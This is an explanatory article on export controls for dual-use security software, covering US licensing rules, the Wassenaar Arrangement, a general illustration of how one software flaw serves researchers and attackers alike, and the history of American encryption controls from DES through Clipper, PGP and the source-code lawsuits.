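# Controlling dual-use security software: encryption, intrusion tools, zero-day exploits and AI models

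## What export controls are and why security software is hard to classify

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission, called a licence, before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country or to a foreigner. They cover weapons as well as dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Much security software is dual-use. The same encryption program can protect a bank's transfers or an army's orders, and a program that breaks into computers can help a company test its own defences or help a spy. Since the 1970s, governments have tried to control such software, first encryption, then tools for breaking into computers, the trade in undisclosed software flaws and, in 2026, AI models that can find and exploit those flaws.

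Most of the disputes have arisen under American law, which divides export controls between two departments. The State Department controls weapons and military services through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to everything on the United States Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control most commercial goods, software and technology. BIS's *Introduction to Commerce Department Export Controls* describes these items as "dual-use", but adds that the EAR also cover purely commercial items with no obvious military use.

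Export rules depend heavily on which department controls a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a report to Congress updated in 2001, described the State Department's controls as the stricter ones. Arms exporters had to register with the government before they could get a licence, and courts could not review a decision to put an item on the Munitions List. The State Department also did not have to consider whether foreign firms were already selling the same thing. This is a particular problem for software, since programmers abroad can often write an equivalent.

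### How a licence requirement works

Under Commerce Department rules, an exporter may proceed without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one, as the Bureau of Industry and Security states at the start of its *General Prohibitions*. Older guidance from the Bureau says that "a relatively small percentage" of American exports need a Commerce licence. The exporter has to work out whether a given sale is among them. The Bureau's *Steps for Using the EAR* reduces this to five questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

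Under list-based control, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item and the destination. On the Commerce Control List, the bureau defines items by technical features and assigns each a classification number and one or more reasons for control. Gravity meters, for example, are listed under 6A007 and controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. If the chart has an X for the buyer's country under any of the item's reasons, the sale needs a licence unless the exporter meets all the conditions of a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without one. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99, and most EAR99 items can go to most places without a licence.

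End-use controls depend on who will receive an item and what it will be used for. Without a licence from the bureau, nobody may knowingly export any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list, to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use. Most licence exceptions do not apply. Some of these controls name particular foreign companies on the Entity List, while others cover purposes such as work on missiles or nuclear explosives.

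The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), includes both kinds of control. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. This requirement depends on the chip and its destination. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or certain other places. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these other places are the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. This second requirement can apply even when neither the chip nor the destination country raises concern, because it depends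 on whom the data centre serves.

The weak point of an end-use control is the word "knowingly", because an exporter may have no idea what a buyer intends. The government may know more, and it can share its conclusion without the evidence by sending an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a specified export now needs a licence. A 2001 edition of the rules, from the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security), allowed it to inform exporters "either individually by specific notice or through amendment" of the regulations. A 2008 rule from the renamed bureau made clear that a company so informed must get its licence before proceeding with the deal, even for items not on the control list.

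These letters are quick and private. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Just Security, a legal journal, traced the power to issue them to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and to concerns about weapons of mass destruction. It noted that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a precursor to public rules. It said the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's AI models was probably an unprecedentedly broad use of the same power.

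The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each export control violation. Without a criminal trial, the bureau can impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The State Department's equivalent is $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). Both agencies' 2025 civil maximums still apply because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for a 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

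Large firms are hurt most by fines set as a multiple of the deal's value. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The bureau can also ban a company from exporting altogether, and other businesses then break the law if they join it in an export deal.

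### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", including by email. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to that person's country. The release can happen through a document, a conversation or a look at a screen.

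The deemed-export rule covers source code, the text that programmers write and read, but not object code, the translation that a machine runs. An engineer in Boston who shows a foreign colleague a program's source code has made an export, but handing over the finished program is not one. The EAR and the ITAR also treat nationality differently. Under the EAR, the export counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, it counts as going to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The Commerce Department therefore treats a Canadian born in Iran as Canadian, while the State Department treats the same person as both Canadian and Iranian.

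Both systems exclude information that is already public. The EAR's exclusion is in *Published*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it public without restricting its further distribution. This includes making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It also includes sending a paper to journal editors or conference organisers in the hope that they will accept it and make it public. The two exceptions are encryption software, which can remain controlled after publication, and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which do remain controlled. The ITAR's exclusion, in the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, covers information "in the public domain".

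In 2026, a dispute arose over how far these definitions fit an AI model that stays on its owner's servers while people use it over the internet.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

A country that controls a product alone may just lose sales to other countries, so governments coordinate their control lists. They do this for conventional arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including the United States, most of Europe, Japan, India and Russia. China and Israel are not members.

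The members keep a munitions list, which covers items from tanks to ammunition, and a dual-use list, which has categories for computers and for information security. In 2013 they added entries to the dual-use list on intrusion software, which is roughly software that gets past a device's protections. Representatives of all the members normally meet once a year and decide everything by consensus, so any one government can block a new entry or a correction to a bad one.

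An entry agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement does not bind exporters until a government puts it into national law. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that some states have to amend their own control list, and the new item remains uncontrolled there until they do. Israel is outside the Arrangement, but it has a law that refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so new entries apply there immediately.

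Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to license a sale. Every six months, members report their arms transfers, along with transfers and refusals of certain dual-use goods. Members of COCOM, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced, could veto one another's exports, but Wassenaar has no veto and no court or inspectorate to punish a member that licenses what the others would refuse. The Carnegie Endowment's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), testimony to a US government commission, called the arrangement voluntary and nonbinding and warned that companies were likely to look for favourable jurisdictions.

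### One flaw and its users

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code, or a technique, that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for one. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix the flaw. Spyware is software that runs secretly on a person's device and sends out messages, location or sound from it. It usually needs a way onto the device, which an exploit can provide.

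Suppose, for example, that many companies run a mail program that makes a preview of every picture it receives. Each picture file begins with a number giving its size. The program sets aside that much memory, then copies in the rest of the file without checking that it fits. If the file is larger than the number indicates, the extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled author can write that data so that the computer runs instructions hidden in the picture.

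A researcher in Boston notices a missing check in a mail server's software. She has found a vulnerability, and it is a zero-day because the software's maker doesn't know about it. To confirm it, she creates an image file that makes the server open its calculator, a traditional harmless demonstration. The file is both a proof of concept and an exploit.

She sends it to the maker, whose engineers need it as much as she did. They run it to reproduce the fault, add the missing check, and run it again to confirm that it no longer works. Then they release the corrected version, the patch. Unfortunately, the patch also reveals where the fault was, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see which line changed. Customers who are slow to update remain exposed.

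Some months later, a bank hires a firm to attack its systems with permission, which is called a penetration test. The tester sends the bank's mail server the same picture, but replaces the calculator instructions with ones that give him remote control. The attack works because the bank never installed the patch, and he says so in his report. A criminal then sends the same picture to a hospital, and an intelligence service sends it to a newspaper with spyware as the hidden instructions. If the intelligence service had found the flaw before the researcher did, or bought it from someone who had, there would have been no patch to install.

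The part of the file that defeats the mail program is the same in every case. The hidden instructions vary, but the tester's and the criminal's may well be identical. The difference between the two men is that the tester has a contract with the owner of the machine. A control list can't record that difference, and an entry that describes the picture by its technical features will cover either all of the researcher, the engineers, the tester and the spy, or none of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that the Carnegie Endowment quotes, went further and argued that only a price tag separates an academic proof of concept from a zero-day for sale. That overstates it a little, since exploits for sale tend to be more reliable than demonstrations, but reliability is a matter of degree and makes a poor legal boundary.

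End-use controls seem like the better tool because they depend on who the customer is. They work tolerably when a firm sells to a few known governments, but much less well when a researcher posts her work publicly.

The EAR can cover a researcher's private warning to a software maker but not her publication of the same material. If the maker's engineers are in Munich, her email to them is an export. Explaining her source code to a Brazilian colleague down the corridor is a deemed export to Brazil. Whether either needs a licence depends on what the control list contains. But if she posts everything on a public website, where attackers and defenders can both read it, the published-information exclusion takes it outside the EAR, even though a private warning is much safer for everyone who runs the program.

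### Software compared with a machine part

Governments developed export controls for physical goods, which are easier to control than software. Each machine part has to be manufactured, has a weight and a price, and can be inspected at customs. Software can be copied at no cost, so one copy abroad can supply any number of users. Refusing a licence can keep a country short of gravity meters for years, but with a program it can at best delay the first leak.

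The encryption rules show how awkward the adjustment is. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, putting controlled encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach is an export unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. For certain products, these include checking that the requesting computer's address does not belong to a foreign government, displaying a notice about export law, and having the recipient affirm that the software is not meant for a government user. A foreign agency could get past these checks in minutes by using a private internet account and giving a false answer.

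Much of an exploit's value lies in knowledge that people carry in their heads. A researcher could delete every file, fly to another country and recreate the exploit from memory. American regulators have disagreed about whether to control this. The Commerce section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted the use abroad of personal knowledge acquired in the United States as a release of technology. In the same year, the State Department's section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) exempted "mere travel" by a person whose knowledge included technical data. Commerce's present definition of a release lists only inspection and oral or written exchange. It therefore covers what the researcher tells people abroad but not the trip itself, and regulators can enforce it only if they learn of the conversation.

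Finally, source code is partly speech. Programmers read it, teach from it and use it to argue, but it also makes a computer do things. Americans who challenged the encryption controls on free speech grounds under the First Amendment won some cases and lost others. The Congressional Research Service found that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw the code as essentially expressive or essentially functional. The current EAR still reflect that uncertainty, since they do not apply to a printed book of encryption source code but do apply to the same code on a disk.

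## Encryption as a controlled weapon, 1976 to 1998

American export law treated encryption as a weapon long before businesses had much use for it. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, the key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the best ciphers were government secrets. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, largely decided policy on these ciphers. The State Department listed cipher machines as munitions, and few people outside government wanted to export them.

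### How encryption left government hands

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified government data and recommended it to businesses. IBM had designed the cipher, and the NSA had suggested changes. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, but the standard used a 56-bit key, which made the cipher considerably weaker. Critics also suspected the NSA of adding a backdoor. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely, and some of the NSA's suggestions seem to have strengthened DES against an attack that few people knew about at the time.

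The National Bureau of Standards published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) algorithm, so programmers in any country could write their own version. DES became a U.S. federal standard in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

DES still had the practical drawback that the sender and receiver need the same key and have to exchange it secretly beforehand. That is feasible for an embassy with a courier, but not for a shop with a million customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution called public-key cryptography. Each person has a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) treats this publication as the start of the whole dispute. A year later three mathematicians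 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built RSA, a working system based on the idea.

Foley (2019) recounts in *Regulating Contested Reality* that Hellman later called the NSA's reaction "apoplectic". An NSA employee unofficially warned the engineers' professional body that a talk by the Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, then lifted it. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, argued in public that the government had too little power over private research, but he got only a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms rules to publications was unconstitutional.

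The government then turned from research to products. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that officials soon saw they could still control deployment, meaning the encryption that companies built into their products. No one seriously tried to get Congress to restrict encryption at home. Export law was enough, because American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad.

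### What the agencies feared to lose

The NSA mainly feared that ordinary traffic would become unreadable. It worried less about an enemy obtaining an unbreakable cipher, since the major powers already made their own. An interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. If very few messages are encrypted, encryption marks a message as interesting. But if even a few percent of the world's traffic were encrypted, Diffie and Landau explain, the system could no longer sort it and its disks would fill with material that might be worthless, and weak encryption would cause this problem almost as effectively as strong encryption.

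Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, made a similar point when Jarvis and Martin interviewed him for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. He said the agency expected criminals and terrorists to write their own encryption. It would have been happy with a world in which no company earning more than $10 million a year wrote any, because it believed small firms would make mistakes it could exploit.

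Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read the world's messages would decline, and the controls were meant to slow that decline, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996). Any company that wanted to export a new product had to explain how it worked, so licensing also gave the NSA detailed knowledge of new products and a chance to influence their design.

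The FBI got involved later. Foley found no police concerns in the public debates of the early 1980s, when computers belonged mostly to businesses. By 1992, the FBI was warning in a classified report that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. The bureau wanted the public to have encryption that adversaries couldn't break but police could decrypt in real time, and it wanted to prohibit all other encryption.

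### The munitions list and the 40-bit deal

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed an individual State Department licence. The exporter had to name the final customer and wait weeks or months. This suited the sale of a few cipher machines to a friendly army, but a software company selling through shops and distributors often did not know who its customers were.

By 1990, the State Department had gradually handed the Commerce Department control over products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. Banks could get strong encryption for moving money because officials thought the financial system worth protecting. Encryption that kept ordinary messages secret mostly stayed on the munitions list.

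In 1992 the software industry and the NSA struck a deal over mass-market programs. A program could move to the Commerce Department's list if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key, and if users could not alter the encryption. The State Department sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data and sent back the result, and the program qualified if the result matched the known answer. After that single review, the company could sell the program abroad without asking again.

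The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The detailed conditions came from a State Department document rather than the regulations. The document was first published in a departmental newsletter, and officials could change it without public comment. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA could easily read anything it allowed to be exported. The committee pointed out that, on this reasoning, the agency and the industry could never agree on any limit.

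### What the key lengths meant

A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no flaw that offers a shortcut, an attacker has to try keys one by one, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them. The table shows how long a machine testing 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of one built in 1998, would need to try every key.

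| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 2^64, about 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | 2^80, about 1.2 × 10^24 | 426,000 years |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The last figure is about nine billion times the age of the universe. Yet Diffie and Landau observe that a 128-bit cipher seemed to cost no more to build or run than a weaker one, so customers saw no reason to accept less. This made key length a poor subject for compromise. Keys limited to 40 bits were too weak to protect a company's personnel records, but their wide use would still have obstructed the NSA's sorting.

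Computers in the mid-1990s tested far fewer than 90 billion keys a second, but they could still break 40-bit encryption. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French computing institute, took up a public challenge to read an order form sent to the browser company Netscape in its "secure" mode. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching a little more than half the possibilities. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer, also in eight days. A year later, RSA Data Security offered a prize for breaking a 40-bit message, and Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won it in three and a half hours with about 250 university workstations.

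DES, with its 56-bit keys, has 65,536 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher. Volunteers pooling tens of thousands of computers over the internet took 39 days to find a single DES key. American officials maintained that decrypting one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built a machine to prove them wrong. It was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, with more than 37,000 search units working at once, according to Rambus. The machine cost less than $250,000, most of it for one-time research and design.

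In July 1998 this machine found a DES key in 56 hours. The search was somewhat lucky, since at EFF's figure of 88 billion keys a second it had covered only about a quarter of the possible keys. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) put the machine's average search time at 4.5 days. In January 1999, the machine and nearly 100,000 computers on the internet together found a key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

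Diffie thought the machine mattered more than the volunteer networks had. Nobody can hide a search that involves thousands of strangers, so nobody could use one to attack a real secret message, but a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could run a machine like this in secret. EFF published the complete design, but only as a printed book, because putting it on the internet might have broken the export rules.

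### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that encrypted calls with DES. It was the first such product marketed by a major company, and officials foresaw a mass market for phones that police couldn't tap. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. It would give the public much stronger encryption than DES, but the government would keep a copy of the key, an arrangement called key escrow. Use would be voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper phones that the rest of the market would adopt them too.

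The NSA designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, which used 80-bit keys. It kept the design secret so that nobody could use the cipher without the access system that came with it. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split its copy of that key into two parts, each useless without the other, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the renamed Bureau of Standards) and the other to the Treasury.

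For each call, the two phones agreed on a new temporary key. The chip then sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, the temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key, and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the block. The chip encrypted the whole block with a key common to all Clipper chips. Police who recorded the call could remove this outer layer and read the serial number. With a court order, they could get both parts of the permanent key, unlock the temporary key and listen to the call. The receiving chip examined the checksum first and refused to work if it was wrong, which was supposed to stop users from faking the block or leaving it out.

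In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had 16 bits, which allowed only 65,536 values. A user could feed the chip random blocks until one passed, which took about that many attempts on average. The other phone would accept the block, but police would find only noise in it. A criminal could therefore use Skipjack, the government's best public cipher, without leaving police a usable copy of the key. The attack did not break Skipjack itself or expose anyone's calls.

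A panel of outside experts had reviewed Skipjack and found it sound. They estimated that the cost of breaking it by trying every key would take 36 years to fall to what breaking DES cost at the time. Skipjack keys have 24 more bits than DES keys, so if the price of computing halves every 18 months, the costs match after 24 halvings, or 36 years. But the panel's leader, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, could not settle the larger complaint about who held the keys.

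Kehl and colleagues report that only two of the 320 comments on Clipper sent to the standards institute were favourable. Critics objected to trusting the government with the keys and to using a cipher that outsiders could not inspect. They also feared that the government would eventually ban all other encryption. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. The government still adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few people bought it.

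### The move to Commerce and the 56-bit bargain

After Clipper, officials offered software companies easier exports in return for building key escrow into their products. In August 1995 they proposed to remove encryption with keys of up to 64 bits from the munitions list if approved escrow agents held the keys. Industry disliked this too. In July 1996 the administration began to call the idea "key recovery" and stressed that it would help customers who lost their keys. Trusted private companies, rather than federal agencies, would hold copies of the keys.

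Vice President Al Gore announced a more generous offer on 1 October 1996. For two years, companies that committed to building and selling products with key recovery could export 56-bit products, including DES, after a single government review. Each licence lasted six months, and a company that made too little progress could lose it. After the two years, the limit for products without key recovery would go back to 40 bits.

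Six weeks later President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The order also excused Commerce from its usual duty to consider whether foreign firms were selling the same thing, which limited what looked like a large concession. Clinton stated in the order that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government couldn't argue the point in public without revealing secrets. Licensing staff moved from State to Commerce too, and Diffie and Landau recall a suspicion that little would change. Justice Department officials also joined the process for the first time.

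Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, responded by forming an alliance to develop key recovery, which grew to more than fifty members. Some of them probably just wanted the licences. Within a year, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in *The New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. Microsoft put weaker encryption in its products, Tech Monitor reported, while Lotus explored a scheme that would give the government part of each key, leaving it fewer bits to search than anyone else. The government also made exceptions, and in June 1997 it let Netscape and Microsoft sell 128-bit software to banks for financial transactions, according to O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography*.

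EFF broke DES in July 1998. In September, before the two years were up, the administration let companies export 56-bit products without any key-recovery plan.

### Why key escrow failed

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" for the Clipper chip, and Foley agrees. They may be right about the chip, but the discovery can't explain why the policy ended, since the administration was still promoting key escrow three years later. Jarvis and Martin sought to explain the policy's end by interviewing eleven participants in early 2021, including NSA and White House officials, lobbyists and campaigners.

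Most of the eleven gave the main credit to industry. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called it "the biggest factor". The companies argued that foreign customers would never buy products whose keys the American government could get, so key escrow would hand the world market to foreign competitors. This argument became much harder to dismiss in 1997, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it outright.

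Baker agreed that this argument won but doubted it was true. He thought companies could have escrowed keys with the authorities in each country where they sold their products, such as Turkey. He said nobody looked into this because nobody relies on the NSA for market studies.

There are other explanations. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, did not think industry had much influence. He credited court rulings against the export rules and public anger about privacy, but McConnell said the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned those cases as relevant. A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields emphasised Congress, where bills to free encryption exports were gaining support, though none had passed when the administration gave up on key escrow. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers, including Diffie and Blaze, concluded that key recovery on the scale police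 wanted would be very expensive and would make everyone less secure. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the organisation that convened them, thought this stopped the government from saying "trust us".

Eleven interviews conducted about 25 years after the events are thin evidence, and some of the interviewees have a stake in the answer. Bidzos organised much of the lobbying and thinks it was decisive. Foley describes industry leaders as supporters of Clipper. AT&T did agree to sell it, but within weeks of the announcement 26 large computer companies, including AT&T, were criticising the plan through their trade association.

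Still, the industry explanation fits how the policy worked. Key escrow was voluntary, so it needed companies to build it and customers to choose it. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that it would fail if the companies didn't want it to work. The technical objections probably contributed by giving customers another reason to refuse it. The government may also have felt less urgency than it expressed. Denning, who advised the FBI and defended Clipper throughout, later said the bureau "was not having all that much trouble" with encryption.

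### Foreign products and the case for delay

Industry groups counted foreign encryption products to show that the controls were only reducing American firms' sales. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association found 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. Trusted Information Systems, a security company whose running survey covered products worldwide, had identified 1,181 by March 1996. In December 1997 it reported DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. A George Washington University survey of June 1999 found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption in nearly 70 countries, and rated their products about as good as American ones on average.

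The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined such claims most carefully, in a study of encryption policy that Congress had requested. It appointed sixteen experts, thirteen of whom received security clearances. So many of the sixteen were former officials that opponents of the controls expected the study to defend government policy.

The committee found alarming weaknesses described in some of the brochures and manuals behind the Trusted Information Systems survey. One British product allowed keys a single character long. An Israeli one could be set to accept no key at all, and had a "super-password" known to the vendor. The survey's compilers had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products. American programs weren't necessarily better, since one amateur reviewer had opened the "protected" files of four popular ones out of eight in under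 two hours. The survey's counts overstated how much good encryption was available.

They also mostly counted separate programs that a user had to find, install and remember to run. Free programs such as PGP were strong but awkward, and few people used them. The threat to the NSA's interception came instead from encryption built into the word processors, browsers and office systems that people already used, and American companies dominated that market. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. The committee concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world.

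Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, write that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and succeeded for forty of them. This is the strongest evidence for the government's case because it comes from critics of the controls. The early success was fairly easy, though, since hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption then. The controls faced a harder test in the 1980s and early 1990s, when businesses were connecting their computers, but most of the traffic the NSA intercepted was still unencrypted.

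It is hard to say how much of this was due to the controls. Americans could legally buy strong encryption, and most of them didn't bother either, so the committee thought a lack of interest in security was probably part of the explanation. But the controls also reduced the supply of strong encryption in the United States. Companies often made only the weaker version of a program, because selling two versions was expensive and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. The FBI itself told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States.

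The committee's main conclusion, published in 1996, was that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law restrict encryption within the United States and that the government relax the export controls without abolishing them, in particular by making DES easy to export.

The delay weakened security at home. Netscape legally sold Americans a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption, but it limited the free download to 40 bits because foreigners could get it too. Most Americans used the download, so they had the same encryption that Doligez had broken in eight days.

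## The court cases, the 2000 rule and what the encryption controls left behind

While officials and software companies bargained over key lengths, people with nothing to sell also challenged the controls. One gave away a strong encryption program that soon spread around the world. Three others sued for the right to publish source code. No court permanently struck down the rules, but by January 2000 the government had abandoned most of them.

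### PGP online and on paper

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. It used public-key cryptography, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He hurried because a 1991 Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read encrypted messages. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he said he gave PGP away so that Americans would have strong encryption before it became illegal to use.

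On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent the program to two friends to put online. One posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. The other put it on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The tag was only a label and had little effect, but Zimmermann recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he had thought it controlled where the message went.

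The US Customs Service began a three-year investigation after Zimmermann and a team of volunteers released a second version of PGP in September 1992. Exporting PGP without a licence could be a crime. In November 1994 customs officers detained Zimmermann at Dulles airport, near Washington, and questioned him without a lawyer although he repeatedly asked for one. He wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he had wanted PGP to spread everywhere but couldn't say so at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent.

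In January 1996 the government closed the case without charging anyone. The prosecutor's letter, published by Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, gave no reasons. Dubois suggested that his client might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a court would rule either that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. The prosecutor told *The Wall Street Journal* that nobody should conclude "the Internet is now free for export", in remarks that McCullagh (1996) copied to a mailing list.

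By then PGP had also left the country as a book. The State Department had already ruled that a printed textbook containing encryption source code was in the public domain. Zimmermann explained in his *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library. MIT Press therefore printed all of PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could read. In January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that the book was free of export controls. When it got no reply, it wrote again to say it would publish unless it heard back within ten days. The book came out in March, and the department still hadn't answered when Zimmermann made his court statement. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book helped to end the criminal case.

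Volunteers repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 1997. They bought the PGP 5 source code in 12 printed volumes, totalling 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. An electronic copy, presumably exported illegally, was already on a Dutch server, but the Norwegian organiser wanted a legal one. Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reported that a University of Oslo website was offering the scanned and proofread code by mid-August, about two months after the books went on sale. The export rules had caused the volunteers this delay and a lot of typing corrections, but had not hindered people willing to use an illegal copy.

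Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's business, used the same route the next year when it arranged for a Swiss firm to write its own version of PGP from a published book. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* notes that the Swiss programmers received no technical help from Network Associates, which therefore believed it had broken no law.

### Three lawsuits over source code

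Phil Karn, an engineer, sued over the different treatment of books and disks. In 1994 he asked the State Department about the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, and then about a floppy disk containing source code from the book. The department cleared the book but classified the disk as a munition.

Karn lost *Karn v. US Dept. of State* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey called the suit a "classic example" of how people needlessly involve the courts. He held that no court could review the decision to put the disk on the munitions list. On free speech, he reasoned that the government was restricting the disk because it would help foreign intelligence targets encode their messages, not because of the ideas it expressed, and courts apply a milder test to such rules. Karn objected that the ban achieved nothing because the ciphers were already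 available abroad. The judge called this a foreign policy dispute and, according to the Congressional Research Service, declined to "delve" into it.

Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had designed an encryption method called Snuffle, built around a hash function, which condenses data into a short string of fixed length. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd, and Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could use a hash function to encrypt data. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him he needed a licence to publish the code, English instructions and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

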